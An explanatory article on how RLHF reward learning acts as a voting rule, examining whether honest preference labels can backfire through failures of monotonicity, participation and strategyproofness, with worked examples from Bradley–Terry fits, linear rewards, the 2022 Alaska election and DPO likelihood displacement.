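# Can an honest preference report backfire? Monotonicity, participation and incentives in reward learning

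## How labels become a reward, and three things a labeler can ask of the process

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many of these judgments from many people, fit a function to them that scores responses, and train the model to produce responses that score well. ChatGPT and Claude were both developed with this kind of training.

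A person who gives these judgments is a *labeler*, and their answer to one comparison is a *report*. A report is honest if it matches the labeler's own preference. Labelers disagree, but their reports are all used to train a single model, so the training procedure has to settle the disagreements, as an election does among voters. Social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, have known for decades that some election rules can leave voters worse off for voting honestly. Whether reward learning can do the same to labelers depends on the details of the procedure.

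### From one label to the trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. It starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on good sample answers. This model produces two responses to a prompt $x$, and a labeler picks one. The record holds the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, but not how strongly the labeler felt. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that the scoring function doesn't receive the labeler's identity either, because the developers combine everyone's data anonymously.

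Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formulated in 1952, according to the short history in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026). It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

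where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

The reward model is the function $r$ that makes the collected reports most probable. Developers find it by maximizing the log-likelihood, summed over all $N$ labels in the pool:

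$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Each label contributes one term, and the slope of that term is the force with which the label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down. This force is $1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, the probability that the current scores give to the opposite answer. It is 0.05 for a label that the scores made 95% likely and 0.95 for one that they made 5% likely. The fit settles where the forces from all the labels balance.

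Training then moves from scores to behavior. The *policy* is the trained model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers look for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected score, minus a penalty for leaving a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from the start of the pipeline. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the scores are accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy under this penalty has an exact form:

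$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/$\beta$), and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more closely the policy follows the scores and the further it can move from the reference. Training only approximates this optimum, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

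Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They solve the policy formula for the score, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry probability. Since only the difference between two scores counts there, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the loss to minimize is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

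DPO uses the same likelihood on the same labels. If the policy could represent any distribution, DPO would produce the same policy as fitting a reward first and then optimizing against it, so results about freely fitted scores also apply to DPO.

### Why pooling makes this a voting rule

Fix a prompt and count the reports. Let $n_{a\succ b}$ be the number that prefer response $a$ to response $b$. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

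$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}\big).$$

This sum depends on the labelers only through the counts, so two pools with the same counts give the same scores, whoever did the labeling. In social choice theory, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking is called a voting rule, and this one treats all voters alike.

Ge and colleagues argue that the pooled fit can't be treated as a measurement in alignment, because people disagree when their values and priorities differ. In that case, the fit determines whose preference prevails. They accept the measurement reading where a common truth exists. If all labelers were noisy observers of a single true quality scale, their disagreement would be error that averages out.

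Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted order is the same as the Borda count's order if every pair of responses is compared equally often and each response has its own score, free to take any value. The Borda count ranks options by their total number of pairwise wins over all ballots.

The proof rests on one equation. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of reports on the pair that prefer $a$ to $c$. Add a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$ to the loss, because otherwise a response that wins every comparison would have a score that grows without limit. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero:

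$$\lambda r(a)+\sum_{c\neq a}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(c))-p(a,c)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every } a.$$

Move the observed shares to one side:

$$\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)=\lambda r(a)+\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r(a)-r(c)).$$

The left side is $a$'s Borda total, up to a constant factor. Adding ½, which equals $\sigma(r(a)-r(a))$, to both sides extends the sum on the right to all responses, including $a$. The right side becomes $H(r(a))$, where $H(t)=\lambda t+\sum_{c}\sigma(t-r(c))$. The function $H$ is increasing and is the same for every response, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue by contradiction from the same equation, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results in 2014.

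Their example, restated here for ten labelers, illustrates the rule. Six labelers rank three responses $a, b, c$ in that order, three rank them $b, c, a$, and one ranks them $c, b, a$. Each labeler reports honestly on all three pairs, which makes 30 reports. Response $a$ collects 12 wins, $b$ collects 13 and $c$ collects 5. Without the small penalty, and with $c$ set at zero, the fitted scores are about 1.17 for $b$ and 1.03 for $a$. So $a$ comes second, even though six of the ten labelers prefer it to both $b$ and $c$. That majority makes $a$ the *Condorcet winner*, the option that a majority prefers to each other option. The fitted model puts $a$'s chance of beating $b$ at 46%, but the observed rate is 60%.

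If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta=1$, the policy produces $b$ 46% of the time, $a$ 40% and $c$ 14%. With $\beta=0.1$, it produces $b$ about 81% of the time, $a$ about 19% and $c$ almost never. The 0.15 gap between the scores of $b$ and $a$, which nobody voted for directly, now makes $b$ about four times as likely as $a$.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that training objectives of this kind act as voting rules, especially Borda, even when their designers intend to be neutral about aggregation. However, Ge and colleagues note that the equivalence with Borda requires unrestricted scores, and that a reward function linear in a response's features cannot always reproduce the Borda order, so Borda is best treated as the benchmark case.

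### Monotonicity, participation and strategyproofness

In the standard model of an election, each voter submits a ranking of all the options, and a rule $f$ picks one winner from the full list of ballots. Three properties, called axioms, describe what an honest voter can count on.

**Monotonicity** protects an option from losing because it gained support. Suppose $x$ wins, and then some voters move $x$ up on their ballots, while nobody moves it down or changes the order of the remaining options. Then $x$ must still win. Grossi (2021) gives this definition in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*.

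**Participation** means that a voter never gets a result they like less by casting an honest ballot than by abstaining. Let $R$ be a set of ballots that includes voter $i$'s honest ballot, and let $R-i$ be the same set without it. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) states the condition as $f(R)\succcurlyeq_i f(R-i)$ for every $R$ and every $i$. A failure of participation is called a *no-show paradox*.

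**Strategyproofness** holds if no voter can ever get a strictly better result by replacing an honest ballot with a false one while everyone else's ballot stays the same. The definition assumes that a would-be manipulator knows all the other ballots. Grossi concedes that this is usually unrealistic but defends it as a worst-case assumption.

| Axiom | The comparison | What must not get worse |
|---|---|---|
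| Monotonicity | Ballots with less support for the winner against ballots with more | The winning option's position |
| Participation | An honest ballot against no ballot | The result, by the voter's preferences |
| Strategyproofness | An honest ballot against every false one | The result, by the voter's preferences |

Monotonicity is defined without reference to anyone's satisfaction, but Grossi proves that every strategyproof rule with a single winner is monotonic. Suppose such a rule were not monotonic, so that one voter's raising $x$ made $z$ win instead of $x$. Then the rule would not be strategyproof, because a voter who prefers $x$ to $z$, and whose honest ballot is the one with $x$ raised, would do better to submit the ballot with $x$ lower, while a voter who prefers $z$ to $x$, and whose honest ballot is the one with $x$ lower, would do better to raise $x$.

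The converse does not hold. Borda count is monotonic, since moving $x$ up adds wins to $x$ and to no other option, but voters can still manipulate it. In one of Grossi's examples, with seven voters and five options, a voter whose last choice is about to win moves the second-to-last choice to the top of the ballot, which makes that option win instead. Borda responded to this complaint by saying that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

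Participation and strategyproofness differ because abstaining is not a kind of ballot. *Settling the Score* (2023), which studies how a group might divide a budget, notes that neither property implies the other in general. But participation does ensure that a voter cannot gain by completely reversing their ranking, as *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) explains. Under participation, an honest ballot is at least as good for the voter as abstaining. The reversed ballot would be honest for someone with exactly opposite preferences, so it is at least as good for that person as abstaining, and therefore no better than abstaining for the original voter. The original voter's honest ballot is thus at least as good for them as its reversal.

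### The Alaska special election of August 2022

Real elections can break the first two axioms. On August 16, 2022, Alaska held its first ranked-choice election, in which about 190,000 people voted to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. In ranked-choice voting, officials count first choices and, if nobody has a majority, eliminate the candidate with the fewest. Each ballot for that candidate then counts for the next choice listed on it. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich.

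Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, rebuilt the ballots from the state's data. Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated. Of his 53,810 ballots, 27,053 moved to Palin, 15,467 moved to Peltola, and 11,290 listed nobody else, and Peltola won. Graham-Squire and McCune then asked what would have happened if 6,000 people had behaved differently.

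| | Actual election | 6,000 Palin-only voters rank Peltola first, Palin second | 6,000 voters who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first choices | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin, first choices | 58,973 | 52,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich, first choices | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Eliminated | Begich | Palin | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 | Begich 81,859, Peltola 79,451 |

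The middle column shows a failure of monotonicity. Peltola gains 6,000 first choices but loses the seat, because those votes come from Palin, and Peltola then faces Begich instead of Palin in the last round. Begich was the stronger opponent and the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune find that voters preferred him to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also finds him ahead of both rivals in the state's cast vote records.

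The last column shows a no-show paradox. These 6,000 people liked Peltola least, but they elected her by voting honestly. If they had stayed home, Begich, their second choice, would have won. The axiom concerns a single voter, but it is violated here too. If the 6,000 voters, who all have the same preferences, were added one at a time, at least one of them would have to change the result to one they like less.

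By the same counts, any number from 5,164 to 8,407, not just 6,000, produces the reversal in either column. Below that range Palin survives the first count, and above it Peltola beats Begich. The range exists because the race was close, and such cases look rare. Graham-Squire and McCune count this as the third monotonicity failure among hundreds of American ranked-choice elections and as the first documented no-show paradox, though they caution that ballot data for some elections is not public. Even if such failures are rare, the rules still allow them. Fishburn and Brams discovered the no-show paradox in rules of this family, and Moulin later proved that every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has the same defect once there are enough voters and options.

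Reward learning does not eliminate candidates in rounds, so it need not have the problem that arose in Alaska. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that reward learning is monotone in its scores when each response has a free score. But this guarantee applies to a simplified system, and labeling differs from the election model in several ways.

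### How labeling differs from voting

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare voting with preference labeling. In the standard voting model, a voter ranks every candidate, whereas a labeler sees only a handful of the unlimited possible responses and compares them two at a time. The labeler's report is therefore a *partial ballot*. Even an honest report may contain no information about the response the labeler would like best, because the labeler may never have seen it.

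The process also doesn't guarantee who compares what, or how often. The Borda result fails when some pairs are compared more often than others, because each term in the first-order condition then has its own weight and the function $H$ is no longer the same for every response. Suppose the pair $a$ and $b$ comes up ten times as often as the other two pairs for the ten labelers from before, with the same six-to-four split. The fitted scores become about 1.27 for $a$ and 0.94 for $b$, which reverses their order although nobody's opinion has changed. Whoever chooses which pairs to show can therefore influence the outcome, a power that no one has with a ranked ballot.

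A reward model has to score responses that no labeler has seen, whereas an election only involves the candidates on the ballot. A table that stores an independent score for each response cannot score unseen ones. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) points out that a Bradley–Terry fit that pulls scores toward zero gives a score of zero to any response missing from the data. In practice, the reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. All responses share its parameters, so a report on one pair also shifts the scores of other responses, including some that the labeler would have judged quite differently.

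The result is also a probability distribution rather than an election's single winner, because the policy formula leaves some probability on every response that the reference model could produce. "A better result" therefore needs a definition, such as a higher chance of one particular response or a higher expected satisfaction for the labeler over everything the model might produce.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter for incentives. Dai and Fleisig call strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Borda result, arguing that labelers have an incentive to misreport because Borda rewards some false ballots. The two positions are partly compatible, because a labeler could still gain from a lie even if the vast space of responses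 may make it hard to find or small in effect.

Honestly marking one response as better than another can backfire on a labeler in three ways. It can lower the score or probability of the preferred response, which is a failure of monotonicity. It can produce a policy the labeler likes less than the one that would have come from skipping the question, which is a failure of participation. Or it can serve the labeler less well than marking the other response would have, which is a failure of strategyproofness. A rule can avoid some of these failures but not others. For example, Borda count with complete ballots always satisfies monotonicity. It also satisfies participation, because an added ballot gives more wins to the responses it ranks higher and so cannot change the winner to one the labeler likes less. However, it is not strategyproof.

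## Monotonicity when the reward is a table of scores or a linear function

Pools of labels rarely cover every pair equally, so the monotonicity of Borda count does not automatically extend to reward learning. A separate proof shows that reward learning is monotonic when every response has its own free score. When responses share features, as they must in any reward model that can score new text, adding a single honest label can violate monotonicity.

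### One free score per response

Noothigattu and colleagues define monotonicity for a pool of comparisons. Take two pools that differ only in that the second contains more labels "$a$ over $b$". Let $r$ be the best-fitting scores for the first pool and $\tilde r$ those for the second. Monotonicity requires, for every response $x$,

$$\tilde r(a)-\tilde r(x)\;\ge\; r(a)-r(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde r(b)-\tilde r(x)\;\le\; r(b)-r(x).$$

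The condition is demanding: $a$ may not lose ground to any response, including those that the new labels don't mention.

They prove that maximum-likelihood scores satisfy this condition in every model where $a$ beats $b$ with probability $F(r(a)-r(b))$ and $F$ is strictly increasing and differentiable, with a concave logarithm. The Bradley–Terry model, in which $F$ is the logistic function, is one example. The result requires each pool to have a unique best fit. For Bradley–Terry, this means that every group of responses short of the full set has lost at least one comparison to a response outside the group.

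The earlier example with ten labelers shows the effect. Their reports gave scores of 1.17 to $b$, 1.03 to $a$ and 0 to $c$. Suppose an eleventh person compares only $a$ and $b$, and picks $a$. Then $a$ and $b$ tie at $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Relative to $c$, $a$ has gained 0.07 and $b$ has lost 0.07.

For three responses, Noothigattu and colleagues sketch a proof that adding "$a$ over $b$" labels cannot raise $b$'s score relative to $a$'s. They fix $a$'s score at zero in both the old and new fits, and suppose that $b$'s score rises. The new scores would then fit the added labels worse than the old scores do. They would also fit the original labels no better, because the old scores were the best fit to those. The old scores would therefore fit the enlarged pool better than the new ones, which contradicts the new scores being the best fit to it.

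The second step deals with $c$. Let $\psi(t)$ be the best score for $c$ when $a$ is fixed at 0 and $b$ at $t$. This function never decreases, because the labels between $b$ and $c$ pull $c$ up when $b$ rises. Labels between $a$ and $b$ don't involve $c$, so adding more of them doesn't change $\psi$. Since $b$ has not risen, $c=\psi(t)$ has not either, so $a$ has not dropped relative to $b$ or $c$. Fixing $b$ at zero instead gives the other half of the theorem.

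With more than three responses, many scores move at once and the proof is much longer. Noothigattu and colleagues credit González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014) with an easier proof for the Bradley–Terry model only. The theorem applies only to the two responses in the label. In one simulated pool of four options, extra labels for one option over another reversed the order of the other two.

The guarantee can also lead the scores to contradict a majority. A label "$b$ over $c$" raises $b$ relative to every other response, so enough of these labels can put $b$ above a response that most people prefer to it. Suppose $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 3 to 2. If $b$ beats $c$ by 4 to 1, the fitted scores of $a$ and $b$ are equal. If $b$ beats $c$ by 10 to 1, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' example, $b$ leads $a$ by 0.32. This violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the scores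 to follow the majority on every pair whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit violated this requirement in 16.6% of random pools of three options with such a ranking. The fit to the ten labelers' original reports also violates it, although those reports cover every pair equally.

Free scores are more reliable when everyone agrees. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that these scores satisfy a form of *Pareto optimality*, the requirement that if everyone prefers one response to another, the scores agree. Their version applies when $a$ beats $b$ more often than it loses to $b$, and has more wins and fewer losses than $b$ against each other response. If the fit scored $b$ above $a$, swapping the two scores would fit the labels better.

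### Graded comparisons

In some systems, people grade how much better one option is than another. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) extend monotonicity to these grades in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. They add a penalty on squared scores, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ and ensures that every pool has exactly one best fit. They prove that an option's score strictly rises whenever one of its existing comparisons improves and the others stay the same. They also prove that, with grades between −1 and 1, changing or adding one comparison moves the list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most $4\sqrt2\,\sigma^2$. This bound disappears without the penalty. Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare videos to steer a recommender, uses a model of this family.

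Adding a new grade is different from changing an old one, because in this model a new comparison raises $a$'s score only if its grade exceeds the one that the current scores predict. Suppose the scores predict that $a$ beats $b$ with a grade of 0.8, and a new labeler honestly reports 0.3. The report lowers $a$'s score even though the labeler prefers $a$. This is sensible estimation, because 0.3 is evidence of a smaller gap, but a labeler who wants to help $a$ would have done better not to report. A two-way label avoids the problem because "$a$ over $b$" is always the highest grade available, which is higher than any finite scores predict.

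### How shared features reverse the effect

A linear reward scores each response $a$ as $r(a)=\theta\cdot x_a$, where $x_a$ is a list of the response's numerical features and the weights $\theta$ are the same for every response. Training adjusts only the weights. The linear case is relevant to practice because, as Ge and colleagues point out, a neural reward model is linear in its last layer's inputs if developers hold the earlier layers fixed.

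*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* gives a very small case in which a linear reward is not monotone. Three responses have features $a=(1,0)$, $b=(2,0)$ and $c=(0,1)$, so their scores are $\theta_1$, $2\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. There are no data yet and all scores are zero. One labeler then reports "$a$ over $b$". With the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty of half the squared norm of the weights, training minimizes

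$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\theta_1}\big)+\tfrac12\big(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2\big),$$

because $r(b)-r(a)=\theta_1$. The slope in $\theta_1$ is zero when $\theta_1=-\sigma(\theta_1)$, which gives $\theta_1\approx-0.40$, and $\theta_2$ stays at zero. The next table adds the policy that follows from these scores if the reference model gives the three responses equal probability.

| Response | Score before | Score after | Probability before | After, $\beta=1$ | After, $\beta=0.1$ |
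|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (praised) | 0 | −0.40 | 33% | 32% | 2% |
| $b$ (rejected) | 0 | −0.80 | 33% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| $c$ (not shown) | 0 | 0 | 33% | 47% | 98% |

The praised response falls below $c$, which the labeler never saw. If the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, the policy almost never produces the praised response.

The label worked on its own pair, since $a$ now leads $b$ by 0.40. This holds for any family of reward functions if training finds the exact optimum, because the first step of the three-response proof relies only on each fit being the best available. The second step fails here because it needs $c$'s score to move freely in response to $b$'s. Since $a$ and $b$ differ only in how much they have of the first feature, the label is evidence only that this feature is bad, and $a$ has some of it too.

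The failure comes from the overlap between features, not from nonlinearity, since nothing in the example is nonlinear. If the three responses instead have the features $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the same linear method becomes a table with an independent score for each response. The same label then gives $a$ a score of 0.34 and $b$ a score of −0.34, and leaves $c$ at zero.

One could defend the reversed result if the labeler's taste is linear in the features. If the first feature is length and the labeler picked the shorter answer, it is reasonable to guess that they would like a still shorter one, and a later label "$a$ over $c$" could correct that guess. But someone who likes answers of medium length would prefer $a$ both to $b$ and to an answer with features $(0,0)$, and no linear reward can represent that. Even for a labeler whose taste is linear, the model has ranked $c$ above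 $a$ without any evidence about the second feature.

### Features that keep the guarantee

Whether this happens depends on the overlap between responses. Let $X$ be the Gram matrix of the features, whose entry $X_{ab}=x_a\cdot x_b$ measures the overlap between $a$ and $b$. Starting from no data, a small upward push on $b$ also moves $a$'s score in proportion to $X_{ab}$. A label "$a$ over $b$" pushes $a$ up and $b$ down equally, so $a$'s score changes in proportion to $X_{aa}-X_{ab}$. In the example this is $1-2=-1$. If there are only two responses with different features, the guarantee holds exactly when $x_a\cdot x_b$ is no larger than the squared length of either vector. Features of equal length always meet this condition.

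Labels already in the pool tie the scores of compared responses together, so the matrix of effects becomes $M=(I+XH)^{-1}X$, where $H$ measures how strongly the existing labels link each pair. Monotonicity then requires $M_{aa}\ge M_{ab}$ for every pair, which means that a push on $a$ must move $a$'s score at least as much as an equal push on $b$ does.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity* identifies a class of features, called *diffusion embeddings*, for which this holds whatever labels the pool contains. Features belong to this class if, for every $\lambda>0$, the inverse of $X+\lambda I$ has no positive entries off the diagonal and each of its rows has a positive sum. The three-response example fails this test because the inverse's row for $b$ is proportional to $(-2,\;1+\lambda,\;0)$, which has a negative sum whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.

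The name comes from a comparison with heat. A label acts as a pump that moves heat from $b$ to $a$, and the heat then spreads between related responses and gradually leaks away. Under the condition on the inverse, a response warms at least as much when heat enters there as when the same heat enters elsewhere. The proof replaces heat with a random walk that moves among the responses and eventually stops. Up to a factor that depends only on $a$, $M_{ab}$ is the probability that a walk starting at $b$ ends at $a$. A walk from $b$ must first reach $a$ to end there, while a walk from $a$ is already there, so $M_{aa}\ge M_{ab}$. The argument still holds with more labels, because they only add links between responses.

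Categories that don't overlap pass the test. Suppose each video belongs to exactly one channel, and its score is a channel score plus an individual part. The Gram matrix then has a block of ones for each channel, plus a multiple $\mu$ of the identity once the individual part and $\lambda$ are included. For a channel with $k$ videos, the inverse of its block is

$$\frac1\mu\Big(I-\frac{1}{k+\mu}J\Big),$$

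where $J$ is the matrix of ones. Its off-diagonal entries are negative and each row sums to $1/(k+\mu)$, which is positive. Such a model can generalize, since a new video inherits its channel's score, and it is still monotone.

However, the guarantee can fail with two category systems at once, even though each system is safe alone. In the paper's example with five responses, the first system groups responses 1, 2 and 3, and the second groups 3, 4 and 5. For one pattern of existing comparisons, $M_{22}$ is about 0.90 and $M_{23}$ about 0.95, so a label "2 over 3" lowers the score of response 2. Overlapping categories are normal for text, because answers to a prompt differ in language, length, tone and much else at once.

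The paper also tests whether features drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution guarantee monotonicity, for 2 to 15 responses and 1 to 15 features. They were more likely to do so when there were many features per response, and much less likely when responses far outnumbered features. Language models fall in the second case, because they can produce vastly more responses than their reward models have features. But learned features aren't random, and features fail the test if even one possible pool would make one label backfire, so the simulations don't measure the share of labels that backfire.

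Giving each response an individual score in addition to the shared features made the guarantee hold much more often in the simulations. The paper also proves that, for any fixed pattern of existing comparisons, the guarantee holds if the individual part is large enough relative to the shared one. But a model that relies more on individual scores learns less about new text.

### When the fit reverses a unanimous preference

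Shared features can also make the fitted reward contradict a preference that every labeler holds. Ge and colleagues prove that linear rewards trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even when every labeler ranks every response. Their theorem covers a broad class of convex losses.

Their counterexample starts with three responses, $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$, and adds a near copy of each. The copies $a'$ and $b'$ have a small amount $\varepsilon$ less of the first feature, and $c'$ is at $(-\varepsilon,\delta\varepsilon)$ for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A majority of labelers rank the six responses $a,a',b,b',c',c$, and the rest rank them $c',c,b',b,a',a$. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, and the two groups disagree on the other fourteen pairs.

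Those fourteen disputes determine the two weights. If seven in ten labelers belong to the majority, the weights approach $(0.58,\,0)$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The score of $c'$ is then about $-0.58\,\varepsilon$, below $c$'s score of 0, so the fit reverses the one preference that all labelers share. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority's ranking puts $c'$ above $c$.

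Another linear reward, with weights $(\delta,2)$, reproduces the majority's ranking exactly and respects the unanimous pair, but its loss is higher. The published proof uses the wrong weights for the majority, $(1,1)$, which would rank $c$ above $c'$. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also reports an incorrect value in the proof and notes that a correction saves the theorem. The reversed pair has nearly identical features, so the score gap is small, and the construction gives little indication of how large such reversals are in practice.

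Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the mechanism with a single labeler. The weight vector has length at most 1, a limit they call a budget, and the responses are $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.01,\,0.01)$. A labeler with weights proportional to $(0.1,\,1)$ ranks them $a,c,b$ and reports all three pairs honestly. The comparisons with $a$ span a large distance in feature space, so getting them right by a wide margin reduces the loss a lot, while the comparison between $c$ and $b$ barely affects it. The fit therefore puts almost all the weight on the first feature, and $c$ ends up below $b$. With several labelers no explicit limit is necessary, because when they disagree the loss penalizes large score differences, which limits the weights in a similar way.

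Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward function doesn't remove the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $d$, both axioms can fail with three labelers, two of whom agree completely. The construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for quadratic rewards and 112 for degree ten. It includes enough disputed responses to determine the entire polynomial, then adds one that everyone ranks the same way relative to a nearby response. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters stay within a suitable finite range. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of transformers with a fixed architecture. These results show that failures are possible, but don't measure how often a deployed reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

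*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from features that cannot distinguish certain responses, and it shrinks as features become richer. The second comes from majority cycles, in which people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, so that no set of scores fits all three pairs. Richer features can expose more such cycles. In experiments on three preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. These results concern how well scores fit the pool, not unanimity, but they are another reason to doubt that more features are always better.

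### Changing the rule or the data

Ge and colleagues repair the failures by replacing the loss with a voting rule. The rule counts how many other responses each response beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest count. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It is also monotone for the winner, meaning that a response ranked first stays first if a labeler moves it up. Lower-ranked responses have no such guarantee. The rule also requires the majority's choice on every pair and the list of unanimous preferences, and developers would have to estimate both from sparse labels.

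Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss but change the comparisons. For a linear reward, a comparison matters only through the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. They prove that if these differences have equal length and cover all directions evenly, and at least two labelers have different tastes, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the data. With such data, each labeler's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the labeler's own. If the fitted vector contradicted a unanimous preference, rotating it toward that preference would reduce its angle to every labeler's vector and lower everyone's loss.

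Both conditions on the data matter. If the lengths vary with direction, Pareto optimality can fail again under the Bradley–Terry loss, even when the directions are evenly spread. Developers can equalize lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder, since a reward model may have thousands of features and real pairs of responses won't spread evenly across all directions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones in neglected directions, but they leave open how many comparisons that would take.

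Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If labelers fall into two groups with different tastes, the axiom requires the reward to follow only the larger group's tastes. If one group grew from 49% to 51% of labelers, its reward would then replace the other group's, even though a compromise might serve both groups better.

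## Monotonicity when a language model is trained on the label

Shared features can break monotonicity in a linear reward, and a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) often makes the praised response less likely than it was before training.

### Likelihood displacement

Pal and colleagues reported the effect in 2024. They saw preferred responses lose probability under DPO when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits, according to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024): the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though training reduces the loss.

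The smallest experiment by Razin and colleagues uses a single label. A prompt contains a statement, and the model answers with a single token (a word or word fragment) to indicate whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. For each of four cases, the table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

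| Model | Label | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

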